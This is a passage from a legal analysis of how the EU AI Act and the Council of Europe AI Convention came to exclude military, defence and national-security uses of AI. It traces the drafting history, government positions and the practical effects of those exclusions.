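Finally, suppose a defence ministry's own laboratory trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and never supplies it to anyone. The duties in Chapter V fall on providers, and an organisation becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. The laboratory therefore does not have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model or protect it against theft. This would be true even without the military exclusion, because, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

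The Act's research exclusions also protect the laboratory before its model reaches the market. Paragraph 8 exempts its development work, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping at this stage.

The exemption in paragraph 6 could last longer because it doesn't end when a model reaches the market, but it is narrow. Pistillo argues that it covers only models built and used solely for science, not those used to develop products. He supports this by comparing it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at improving a product or its manufacture. A model that analyses satellite images for military commanders would fail this test, even if scientists had built it.

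Once the army uses the model in its daily work, recital 97 could conceivably bring it back under the Act. Under the recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Because putting a system into service includes the provider's own use, Pistillo argues that AI companies have duties for unreleased models that their staff already use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model used only internally can also count as on the market if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. Using a model to sort intercepted messages would meet that condition.

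This argument probably fails for a state defence laboratory. Article 3(10) requires supply on the market to be "in the course of a commercial activity", and a laboratory that works only for its own ministry is not trading. A recital cannot remove that condition. Article 2(3) also excludes the system the laboratory builds the model into, so it would be strange if putting that system into service triggered duties for the model.

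A private defence contractor that keeps a model for its own use has a weaker case for being outside the Act, because it uses the model as part of a business. Pistillo suggests that using a model in the provider's own business might count as placing it on the market, although he concedes that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The guidelines offer little help with models still in development. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the Commission had promised to clarify the duties that apply before a model reaches the market but gave no significant explanation.

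If the state laboratory later licensed the model to a civilian company in the EU, it would have to document how it trained the model and, if the model exceeded the threshold, assess its systemic risks, because a public body can be a provider under the Act. Until then, it would not have to tell the AI Office that the model exists, even if it were the most capable model in Europe.

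## How did the AI Act's exclusion grow from military uses to national security?

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded AI for military purposes and did not mention national security. Governments added national security that autumn. A year later they agreed among themselves on a much broader exclusion, which no longer required a system to serve these purposes exclusively. The European Parliament would not accept that version in the final negotiations of 2023. The adopted text keeps national security in the exclusion but restores the word "exclusively".

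The Commission proposes EU laws, and Parliament and the Council of the European Union (the Council) must agree on the text. They usually settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, which involves chairing its meetings and drafting its compromises. Slovenia held it in late 2021, the Czech Republic in late 2022 and Spain in late 2023.

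| Version | Military and defence | National security | Private contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Outside the Act if "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" | No mention | No mention |
| Slovenian compromise, November 2021 | Same as the Commission's proposal | Outside the Act on the same terms as military systems | No mention |
| Council's general approach, November and December 2022 | Outside the Act "if and insofar" as sold or used for such activities; no "exclusively" | Outside the Act on the same terms as military and defence systems | Outside the Act too, "regardless of the type of entity" |
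| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Apparently the Commission's wording | No mention | No mention |
| Spanish presidency's proposal, 24 November 2023 | Same as the general approach | No exclusion of systems, only a promise not to affect national powers over "public security or national security" | Mentioned for all these fields |
| Council's text for the December 2023 trilogue | Outside the Act if sold or used "exclusively" for these purposes | No exclusion of systems, only a promise not to affect national powers | Mentioned for all these fields |
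| Adopted Article 2(3), 2024 | Outside the Act if sold or used "exclusively" for these purposes | Outside the Act on the same terms, plus the promise on national powers | Mentioned for all these fields |

### The Commission's proposal

In a recital, the Commission tied its military exclusion to the EU's common foreign and security policy, which has separate rules in the treaties. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a campaign group, pointed out in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* that the treaty articles on this policy don't define military purposes. It was unclear, for example, whether an army's use of face recognition on a humanitarian mission would count as military.

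The Commission apparently saw no need to mention national security. France told the other governments that the Commission considered the subject outside the regulation's scope "by nature". France added that several institutions feared the Court of Justice would disagree unless lawmakers expressly excluded national security. They had reason to worry, because the Court had held in its *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net* judgments of October 2020 that governments could not escape EU law merely by citing national security.

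France's account comes from the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of written comments from 17 member states that shows what they wanted before the presidency redrafted any of the text.

### What governments asked for in 2021

Eight governments asked the presidency to exclude national security: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Most cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Belgium, Estonia and Latvia wanted to add national security to the Commission's sentence and keep the word "exclusively".

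Sweden gave the fullest legal argument. It wrote that after the 2020 judgments, Article 4(2) might not be enough to keep national security measures outside an EU law, so the Act needed its own exclusion clause. Sweden also considered the Commission's test unrealistic, because very few systems are developed exclusively for national security or defence. It proposed wording, based on the Council's February 2021 draft e-privacy law, that would have extended the exclusion to private firms. Denmark also wanted the exclusion to apply to both public and private bodies.

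The Czech Republic argued that under the Commission's text, an intelligence service could build its own system without complying with the Act, but any system it bought would be a regulated product. It called this "not acceptable" and proposed to exclude systems used "predominantly" for national security or defence. It also doubted that anyone could show an exclusively military purpose in many cases, since an air and space defence system could also be used against an asteroid heading for Earth.

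Other governments were less definite. Finland, which stressed that its views were preliminary, asked how the Act would treat AI for national security. Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to check whether the EU had the power to regulate the sale of AI to national security bodies, because it feared that the Act could later be challenged in court.

Malta, by contrast, wrote that the Act should cover even exclusively military systems, and that lawmakers should allow exemptions only after a public consultation and an assessment of the effects on human rights. Poland's suggestion is hard to follow, but Poland seems to have wanted the military exclusion not to apply to systems that affect civilians.

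These comments are probably incomplete, because the Council blacked out some passages before it released the document in January 2022. One blacked-out passage on the exclusion falls between Spain's comments and Sweden's, where the order of the table would put France's. In its published comments, France proposed a statement that the Act would not prejudice Article 4(2) and said it could accept other wording. It may have asked for more in the blacked-out passage.

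### Slovenia adds national security

The Slovenian presidency published its compromise on 29 November 2021 in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It described the exclusion of national security as the main change to the Act's scope. A new sentence in the compromise excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". The wording was almost identical to what Belgium, Estonia and Latvia had proposed.

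This exempted intelligence services from the Act when they used a system only for national security. It left out the express reference to private firms that Denmark and Sweden wanted, and it kept the test that the Czech Republic and Sweden considered unworkable.

Slovenia also rewrote the recital, removing the link to the common foreign and security policy and justifying the military exclusion on the grounds that public international law was the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Estonia had asked for something similar on autonomous weapons. It had also asked lawmakers to make clear that the Act would apply to a military system once someone used it for civilian purposes, and Slovenia added a sentence saying so. Both points are in recital 24 of the adopted Act.

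### The Council drops "exclusively"

Member states' ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating position, called a general approach, on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it unanimously on 6 December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the position's exemptions for the military, defence and national security to the wishes of "a number of Member States".

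The new version excluded systems sold or used for activities outside the scope of EU law and "in any event activities concerning military, defence or national security". This wording closely follows the draft e-privacy law that Sweden had used as its model and the Czech Republic had quoted with approval. The Czech Republic held the presidency by November 2022.

Removing "exclusively" was probably the most important change. Under the Slovenian text, the Act would still have covered an interior ministry that searched travel records for both intelligence and prosecution. Under the general approach, the ministry could argue that the Act did not apply to the extent that the search concerned national security.

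The Council also extended the exclusion to contractors, and to cases in which a system stays abroad and only its output reaches the EU. Its general approach was more precise than the 2021 versions because it applied the exclusion to each sale or use separately. Those versions had excluded systems "developed or used" for certain purposes, so a company might have argued that a product developed for an army stayed outside the Act even after a bank had bought it.

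France was a prominent defender of this text. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings, analysed by the journalism group Investigate Europe. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden supported France at a later meeting. The French government did not answer the journalists' questions before publication.

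The minutes are good evidence that France fought to keep the exclusion, but not that France started it. The ambassadors approved the general approach the day France spoke, and Slovenia had added national security a year earlier at the request of several governments. Sweden and the Czech Republic had asked in writing for a broader exclusion long before they backed France in person. Malta and Poland had wanted narrower wording but joined the unanimous vote in December.

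### Parliament refuses the Council's wording

Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, seems to have left the Commission's sentence on military purposes unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 24 November 2023, compares the institutions' versions in a table. Parliament's cell for this paragraph is empty, whereas the cells for provisions it wanted to remove contain the word "deleted". Parliament therefore probably entered the negotiations without any national security exclusion in its text, although Article 4(2) would have applied whatever the Act said.

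The Spanish presidency hoped to settle the Act's scope at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023, but the talks were inconclusive. In its November note, the presidency told the ambassadors that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the wording of the Council's general approach. It still considered an explicit national security exception imperative, because doubts might persist about what national security covered.

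Spain's solution was to treat national security and defence separately. It kept the broad wording of 2022 for military and defence activities. For national security, it replaced the exclusion of AI systems with a provision that the Act would not affect member states' powers, whichever body a state entrusted with national security tasks. Spain took parts of this wording from the Data Act, which the EU had recently adopted.

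Spain's draft also protected national powers over public security. That could have weakened the Act considerably, because preventing threats to public security is part of ordinary police work, and the Act regulates how police use AI. A police force using face recognition in a railway station could have argued that the Act's rules interfered with these national powers.

In *The Member States' Wish List*, on the German news site Netzpolitik, Henning published the text that the Council brought to the December trilogue. The reference to public security was gone. The word "exclusively" was back, but only for military and defence purposes, and national security appeared only as a power that the Act would not affect.

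That distinction could have mattered to a company that sold face-recognition software only to an intelligence service. Under the general approach, the sale was plainly outside the Act. Under the December text, the company would have had to argue that rules on its product interfered with the state's powers over national security, and the 2020 judgments suggest that it might well have lost. A company that ran the cameras for the service would have had a better case, because the promise extended to any entity that a state had entrusted with national security tasks.

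### National security returns to the exclusion

Negotiators announced a deal on 9 December 2023. The Council of the EU's press release on the deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), still described national security as a member state power that the regulation should not affect. eucrim's summary of the announcement, *AI Act*, limits the exclusion to AI systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes.

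The adopted Article 2(3) keeps the promise on national powers and also excludes systems used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes". The firm in the example above therefore has a clear exclusion again.

It is not certain when this change was made. Verfassungsblog places it in the final stages of the trilogue, and the Council's press release may have simplified the deal. But Henning noted at the time that experts from the three institutions still had to write the final text and would decide some matters while drafting. Since both the Council's last known proposal and its announcement treated national security separately, the change probably came during this drafting. Neither the Council's documents nor Investigate Europe's reporting identifies who asked for it.

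France was the last government to drop its opposition to the overall deal, which the member states then endorsed in February 2024. Foo reported for Reuters that France did so after obtaining strict conditions that dealt at least partly with transparency. That does not show that France also obtained the national security wording.

The drafting history suggests that a use only partly for national security still falls under the Act. Lawmakers removed the word "exclusively" from the exclusion and then put it back, which gives the Court of Justice good reason to treat it as a real condition. The words "if, and insofar as" in the opening of recital 24 might suggest a broader exclusion, but that opening closely resembles the general approach of 2022 and is probably left over from it. A government that relied on it would be asking the Court to revive wording that Parliament had refused to accept.

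The other question is whether the exclusion covers general-purpose AI models as well as AI systems. When the Council added national security in 2021, the Act had no separate duties for models, which could explain why the exclusion mentioned only systems. By November 2023, negotiators had provisionally agreed to add "models" to the exclusion for scientific research, three paragraphs further down, while the proposals for the military exclusion still mentioned only systems. This makes it less likely that lawmakers left models out of the military exclusion by mistake. A mistake is still possible, because the research wording was ready for confirmation while the military exclusion was still in dispute, and negotiators may not have compared the two.

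### What Parliament got in return

The Council's documents do not show any concession made directly in exchange for the national security exclusion. The exclusion was one of twelve subjects that the Spanish presidency expected to settle at the December trilogue, and the presidency's November note contained offers on several of the others.

Parliament had wanted a longer list of banned practices. The presidency offered to accept bans on indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet and on emotion recognition at work and in education, along with limited bans on sorting people by sensitive characteristics and on predicting individual crimes. It was also willing to add safeguards for live face recognition by police, and to require public bodies and some private firms to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. The presidency called some form of this assessment "absolutely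 necessary" for a deal with Parliament.

These gains mainly affect police forces, employers and schools, because the bans and the assessment do not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

Parliament's team disagreed about how much to concede to the Council. Citing Euractiv's reporting, Henning wrote that the liberal negotiator Dragoș Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least temporarily, as did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats. García Pérez's party governed Spain, which had an interest in concluding a deal during its Council presidency. Brando Benifei, the Social Democrat who led Parliament's work on the Act, opposed them. The dispute was about the Council's whole list of demands, most of which concerned bans and police powers, so it does not show what any of the three thought about Article 2(3).

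Most accounts of Parliament's view of the exclusion itself are anonymous. A source in Parliament who took part in the negotiations told Investigate Europe that the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it". A lawyer working for the conservative group, also speaking anonymously, thought Article 2(3) was contrary to EU law. An official who was in the room recalled that negotiators were exhausted and began discussing the bans only at six in the morning.

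The Council's note confirms that Parliament resisted, which makes the anonymous accounts more credible. "We lost it" is a fair description of the result on national security, since governments obtained an express exclusion that also covers their contractors. But they did not get the 2022 wording, from which the Council had removed "exclusively". The word most likely returned because Parliament resisted, since the Council had no obvious motive to restore it. With "exclusively" back in the text, a product sold to both police and intelligence services has to comply with the Act.

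Maggiore and colleagues also overstate the exclusion when they suggest that police with national security concerns could freely monitor a climate demonstration. Under the Commission's later guidelines, the Act always covers police work against crime. An intelligence service could monitor the same demonstration without the Act applying if its purpose really was national security.

### The 2026 amendments

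Lawmakers had a chance to change the exclusion when they amended the Act in 2026. The Commission had proposed the amendments, known as the digital omnibus, on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the rules and delay those on high-risk systems.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists five subjects left unresolved after a failed trilogue on 28 April 2026, for discussion at the next one on 6 May: the new bans on sexual images, the overlap with product safety laws, the division of work between the AI Office and national regulators, a transitional period for generative AI, and the deadline for setting up test environments for new systems. None of them concerned the military and national security exclusion. Some of the options would have changed Article 2, but only to prevent companies from having to meet similar requirements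 under two laws.

Regulation 2026/1744 changed other parts of Article 2 but not paragraph 3, which proves that the two sides left the exclusion alone. A list of unresolved subjects cannot prove this, because it would omit any change the two sides had already agreed on. The Commission's separate defence-readiness package of June 2025, which aimed to speed up permits and procurement for the defence industry, did not propose changing paragraph 3 either.

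The exclusion nevertheless exempts systems from slightly more duties than it did in 2024, because it applies to every duty in the Act, including those added since. The new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent do not cover a system that a government uses exclusively for national security.

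## What does the Convention exclude, and how did negotiators settle on it?

The Convention excludes national defence completely and lets each party choose whether to apply it to AI that protects national security. The first draft, from June 2022, excluded defence but covered intelligence services, and a draft from July 2023 covered both. Negotiators made coverage of national security optional largely because EU governments wanted the treaty's scope to match the AI Act's. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found from interviews with participants that the United States had argued for including national security.

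### What Article 3 leaves out

Article 3 applies the Convention to activities in the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 narrow that scope. Negotiators finished the wording of these paragraphs in March 2024, in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted them unchanged on 17 May.

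Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This exemption comes with the "understanding" that the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes.

According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers a private firm working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. It applies only "if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security, so the Convention still covers a dual-use system to the extent that somebody intends to use it for other purposes.

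Suppose a customs agency uses an AI system to pick out shipping containers that may hold smuggled cigarettes, and the country's intelligence service uses the same system to look for missile parts. The government has to apply the Convention to the customs agency's searches and to the design and testing of the system for customs work, but not to the intelligence service's searches. Developers would probably design and test the system only once, so the intelligence service would benefit from that work without any duties of its own, much as it would under the AI Act.

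The Convention also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, but according to the Explanatory Report, only if no national security interests are at stake. This condition gives governments more discretion than the AI Act does. The AI Act applies when an interior ministry searches travel records for both intelligence and prosecutions. Article 3(2) of the Convention lacks the Act's word "exclusively", so a ministry outside the EU could treat the intelligence side of the same search as excluded, even if the prosecution side remained covered. EU governments wanted similar wording for the AI Act in 2022, but the European Parliament refused it.

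The Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, according to its introduction. The rule for dual-use systems appears only in that report, so a party could dispute it. This would be difficult, because paragraph 2 of the treaty provision excludes activities rather than whole systems, and one system can serve several activities.

Paragraph 3 excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention would therefore cover a police force that tries out face recognition on a real crowd, but probably not a hospital that tests a diagnostic program on old, anonymous scans. The exclusion is largely temporary, because once developers make a system available, it should in principle comply with the Convention, including in its design and development.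 Parties also agree to exchange information, where appropriate, about significant risks that arise in research.

Paragraph 4 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the Convention's scope, without conditions. The phrase comes from the Council of Europe's Statute.

### An optional exclusion and a fixed one

Under paragraph 2, a government does not have to apply the Convention to its intelligence service, but it may choose to, including the rules on documentation and oversight. It has no such choice for its army, because paragraph 4 excludes defence from the treaty. A government can still pass a national law on military AI, but that law would not implement the treaty.

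This should also affect what the parties can discuss. A government can ask the Conference of the Parties how far "national security interests" extend, because the Conference has the power to interpret the article containing that phrase. How an army should test a targeting system is outside the treaty, so any other party could object to a question about it. The distinction is not clear-cut, because the Explanatory Report describes paragraph 2, too, as an "exception from the scope". But the negotiators used two different wordings in the same article, and readers of a treaty normally assume that such a difference is deliberate.

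Paragraph 4 does not mention that armed forces must respect international law, but the Explanatory Report does. The report's rule for dual-use systems covers only national security, not defence. Suppose an army and a civilian rescue service share a program that plans helicopter flights. Neither the treaty nor the report addresses this case, but common sense suggests that the Convention should apply to the rescue service's flights, since they are hardly a matter "relating to national defence".

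### From the chair's first draft to July 2023

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the treaty. The committee included the 46 member states, the EU, eleven observer states such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry.

The committee's chair proposed the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 30 June 2022. Article 4 excluded only systems "used for purposes related to national defense". The draft covered intelligence services, but Article 8 accommodated them by letting states limit certain rights by law where this was "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society" in the interests of national security, among other aims.

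Article 8 allowed limits on only a few rights, all in Article 7: to learn that an AI system had helped to decide something about you, to receive an explanation, to ask for a human review, and to know when you were dealing with a machine. A secret service could hardly respect these rights in full, since a suspected spy who learned of the system might evade it. The draft's other duties would still have applied. An intelligence service would have had to consider in advance whether using a system was necessary and proportionate, and its staff would have needed training. The draft also listed banned practices, the first being the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people, and Article 8 did not let a government lift that ban by citing national security.

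The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, kept the exclusion for defence and moved the restriction clause to Article 21. The clause no longer mentioned national security, but it allowed limits that were necessary and proportionate "in the pursuit of a legitimate public interest". That phrase almost certainly includes national security, so intelligence services were in much the same position as before. The draft also dropped the separate article on banned practices.

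The chair wrote both of these drafts, so they are good evidence of where the chair wanted to start but not of what governments would accept. Hoxtell dates the real start of negotiations to spring 2023. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had deliberately slowed the talks until it received instructions from the member states in November 2022. By June 2023, governments were discussing a broader exclusion that would cover national security as well as defence, according to EURACTIV's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023).

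The next draft, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, took the opposite approach. Its article on scope excluded some research but neither defence nor national security. Both appeared instead in a restriction clause at the start of Chapter III, which contained principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. The clause allowed exceptions to these principles only if a party's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them and they served to protect national security, defence or one of several other interests.

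Armed forces would thus have come under the treaty for the first time. An army that used AI to rank recruits would have had to respect the principle of equality unless existing law allowed an exception. This test was looser than the first draft's because it did not expressly require an exception to be necessary or proportionate. But the clause allowed exceptions only to Chapter III, so the chapters on remedies and risk management would have applied to armies and intelligence services without any exception for security.

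Governments had not agreed to any of this. Both the article on scope and the restriction clause carried an asterisk, which meant that the chair had drafted them with the secretariat's help and the committee had not yet discussed them. The July draft therefore shows that the people running the negotiations could conceive of covering defence, but not that any government supported the idea.

### The four options of December 2023

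The committee finished its second reading of the text in December. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December again excluded national defence and listed four options for national security that negotiators still had to choose between. The table compares these options with the paragraph the negotiators adopted three months later.

| Text | What a party could do | Which interests counted | Limits on the party |
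|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Not apply the Convention | "Essential" national security interests, including through foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence | Only "if" the activity complied with international law and respected democratic institutions |
| Option A2 | Not apply the Convention | "Essential" national security interests, with the mention of intelligence work still in dispute | Only "if" the activity complied with international law |
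| Option B | Take the measures "that it determines are necessary" | National security interests | Measures consistent with the party's obligations under international law |
| Option C | Restrict the application of the Convention's provisions | "Essential" national security interests | Only "if" the activity was necessary and complied with international law |
| Adopted Article 3(2) | Not apply the Convention | National security interests | An "understanding" that the activity complies with international law and respects the party's democratic institutions |

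Option C was the only restriction clause on the list. Under it, the Convention would have applied to intelligence services by default, and a government that wanted to limit a duty would have had to show that its AI activity was necessary. The clause was still weak, because it required only the activity to be necessary and did not mention proportionality, whereas the June 2022 draft required the restriction itself to be necessary and proportionate. A government that needed an AI system to track a terrorist group could therefore have argued that it did not have to document the system, even if documenting it would have done no harm.

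Option B would have given governments the most discretion, because each party would have decided for itself which measures were necessary. Other parties could have objected that a measure broke international law, but they would have struggled to argue that it was unnecessary.

The adopted paragraph keeps Option A's structure but loosens several of its limits. Most clearly, it drops the word "essential". A state might collect intelligence on another country's position in trade talks, for example, and call this a national security interest, but it would have had more difficulty calling it an essential one. The adopted text also requires a weaker link between the activity and the interest. Option A covered AI systems that a party used "to protect" its interests, while the adopted text covers activities "related to" their protection, which could include an intelligence service's use of personnel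 software.

Negotiators also replaced the condition with an understanding. Under Option A, if an intelligence service used AI to follow opposition journalists without any basis in law, the exclusion would not have applied, and the state would have broken the AI Convention as well as human rights law. Under the adopted text, the government can argue that the exclusion still applies and that only human rights law governs the surveillance. Its opponents could reply that the understanding would then be pointless, because it would have no consequences.

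The government probably has the better argument, because negotiators could have used the word "if" and chose other wording. The Explanatory Report also mentions only one condition for the exclusion, that the activity relates to national security, and treats compliance with international law as a separate duty. Three of the four options in December contained a firmer version of the understanding, so at best civil society organisations prevented a worse loss. Hoxtell counts the understanding as a victory for them, and it is one compared with having no safeguard at all.

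A smaller change is that the adopted paragraph refers to the party's own democratic institutions, whereas Option A referred to democratic institutions in general. An intelligence service that used AI to influence a foreign election would have failed the condition in Option A, but it might not have acted against the understanding in the adopted text unless it also broke international law.

Governments made these changes in private, so the public record does not explain them. Ævarsdóttir (2024) describes the process in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. As the Assembly's representative, Ævarsdóttir could attend the full committee's meetings but not those of the drafting group, which admitted only potential parties to the treaty. The drafting group settled the final compromises on scope at the very end of the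 negotiations, leaving the full committee "no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

### Who wanted national security outside

The best evidence of a government pressing for the exclusion comes from the EU's preparations in 2022. The Commission needed a mandate from the member states before it could negotiate. In August, its *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) proposed negotiating instructions that required the treaty to be compatible with the draft AI Act and did not mention national security.

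After member states commented on the proposal in September, the Czech presidency wrote two alternative versions of the mandate. Both appear in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), dated 7 October. One version accepted that the treaty would cover national security, as the chair's first draft did. It stated that national security was the sole responsibility of each member state and that the subject of the talks fell partly to the EU and partly to its members. The other version directed the Commission to seek a treaty consistent with the AI Act "also as regards the scope". The presidency explained that this meant the treaty should not deal with national security, because the AI Act excluded it.

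But the EU had not yet adopted the AI Act. The exclusion for national security was only in the governments' draft, and Parliament had not agreed to it. The presidency was thus proposing to narrow an international treaty to fit a rule that the same governments were still trying to get into EU law.

The member states adopted the Commission's negotiating mandate on 21 November 2022, according to the Council of the European Union. A Commission official told Hoxtell that the mandate did not authorise the Commission to include national security. The Commission then insisted that the treaty follow the AI Act. Near the end of the talks, it supported excluding AI built exclusively for national security and defence, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. The treaty's exclusion is broader than the Commission had asked for, because it is not limited to AI built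 exclusively for those purposes.

The timing fits as well, since EU lawmakers reached their deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, nine days before the Council of Europe published the four options. With its own law nearly settled, the EU had less reason to compromise on the treaty. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the treaty's exclusions for national security, defence and law enforcement to the Commission's wish for alignment. That overstates the exclusion for law enforcement, which the Explanatory Report keeps in scope unless national security is at stake. It also overstates the Commission's role in the defence exclusion, which was in the chair's draft before the EU had a mandate.

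According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. American officials expected the treaty to be open to any government, and they reasoned that this coverage would force a state that disregarded human rights, such as China, to accept limits on its security services if it joined. They also wanted democratic states to set an example by not exempting themselves. They eventually accepted that the EU and others would not change their position.

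Hoxtell's account rests on two anonymous interviews, one with a government participant in the talks and one with a representative of civil society, conducted more than a year after the talks ended. It is plausible because the two people had different interests in the negotiations and their accounts agree, but it supports only limited conclusions. The Biden administration was offering to bring national security under a treaty of general principles, which each party could carry out in its own way and partly through existing laws. That is a much smaller commitment than letting foreigners inspect an intelligence service. The account also concerns national security, and does not describe any government asking for the treaty to cover armed forces.

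Other governments probably also wanted the exclusion. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 wrote in *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs* that "some states" pushed for a blanket exemption, but did not name them.

### The separate dispute over companies

The best-known dispute in the negotiations was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reported that the United States wanted to exclude them, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The Commission wanted to include companies but exclude security services, which the United States favoured covering.

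Hoxtell traces the American position to domestic law. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could give orders to federal agencies and their contractors but not to companies in general. It could therefore accept binding rules only for governments and for firms acting on their behalf. Under the American plan, the treaty would apply to other companies only in countries that chose to extend it to them. The Commission preferred that the treaty cover companies everywhere except in countries that opted out.

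The resulting Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to address the risks from private companies but lets it choose its own method, which it must announce in a declaration. The United States got most of what it wanted, while the Commission secured the duties to address the risks and declare the method.

Hoxtell explains each concession separately, not as part of a trade. The Commission could not accept rules on national security because its mandate did not allow it, and the United States could not accept rules on companies because it lacked a law to base them on. A trade was still possible, with each side giving way on the subject it cared about less, since the drafting group settled both questions in the same last weeks.

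Both provisions matter when a company works for the state. A security firm that runs cameras for a city council is acting on behalf of a public authority, so the party must apply the Convention to it in full. If the firm runs the same cameras for an intelligence service to protect national security, paragraph 2 lets the party exclude that work. If it runs them for a shopping centre, the party's obligations depend on its declaration.

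### What the Parliamentary Assembly asked for

Before adopting the treaty, the Committee of Ministers asked for the opinion of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which consists of members of the national parliaments. The Assembly replied on 18 April 2024 with *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which proposed changes to both exclusions. The vote was 66 to 0, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*.

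The Assembly wanted to delete paragraph 4 and replace paragraph 2 with a restriction clause for both national security and national defence. The clause would let a party restrict the Convention's application if an AI activity was necessary to protect either interest, complied with international law and respected the party's democratic institutions. This was close to Option C from December, but it added defence and omitted the word "essential".

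The change would have mattered most for armed forces. Under the Assembly's text, an army that used AI to rank recruits would have had to follow the Convention unless it could show that the ranking was necessary for national defence. That would have been hard to show for ranking recruits, but easy for a system that detects incoming missiles. But the clause had the same weakness as Option C, because it did not require the state to keep the restriction to a minimum once the activity was necessary.

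The Assembly can only advise, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with both exclusions intact. Governments had already agreed on the text, and reopening Article 3 could have lost them the support of states that had just accepted it. The Statute was another obstacle, because it places defence outside the Council of Europe's work. The Assembly's vote is evidence that a restriction clause for defence had support among parliamentarians, but governments had seen a similar clause in July 2023 and had restored the exclusion by December.

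### How the exclusion shapes the treaty's future

The exclusion could still narrow or widen in practice once the Convention is in force. Article 23 of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the version that the Assembly received, lets the Conference of the Parties recommend how to interpret the treaty, consider amendments and help parties settle disputes. The Conference could, for example, recommend that parties rely on paragraph 2 only for serious threats, or that they publish a list of the agencies they exempt from the Convention.

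The Conference of the Parties will have little information about how governments use the national-security exemption. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years on what it has done to carry out Article 3(1), which covers public authorities and companies, but does not mention paragraph 2, which contains the exemption. A government can therefore leave its intelligence service out of the Convention without telling the other parties or explaining why a particular activity concerns national security.

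The EU has decided in advance not to take part in such a discussion. Recital 4 of Decision 2026/1080, by which the Council of the European Union approved the Convention in April 2026, tells the Commission to "refrain from discussing or taking any position" on AI activities that protect national security. The recital goes further than the treaty, because it describes these activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention", while Article 3(2) only permits each party to leave them out.

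The instruction matters because of the EU's likely weight in the Conference. If the EU obtained the 27 votes it wants and four states joined it as the first parties, it would hold 27 of 31 votes. The parties have not yet written the voting rules, but under almost any rule a recommendation on national security would be hard to pass if the EU stayed silent. Adopting the rules requires consensus, so the EU can also influence how easily the Conference takes up a subject that one party would rather avoid.

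The member states could not easily speak in the Commission's place either. They are responsible for national security, but they are not parties to the Convention. Each may send one representative with the EU delegation, for which the Commission speaks. The governments that could explain how European intelligence services use AI could therefore attend, but would have no seat of their own. Other parties, such as Norway or the United Kingdom if they ratify, could still raise the subject and exchange information about it among themselves.

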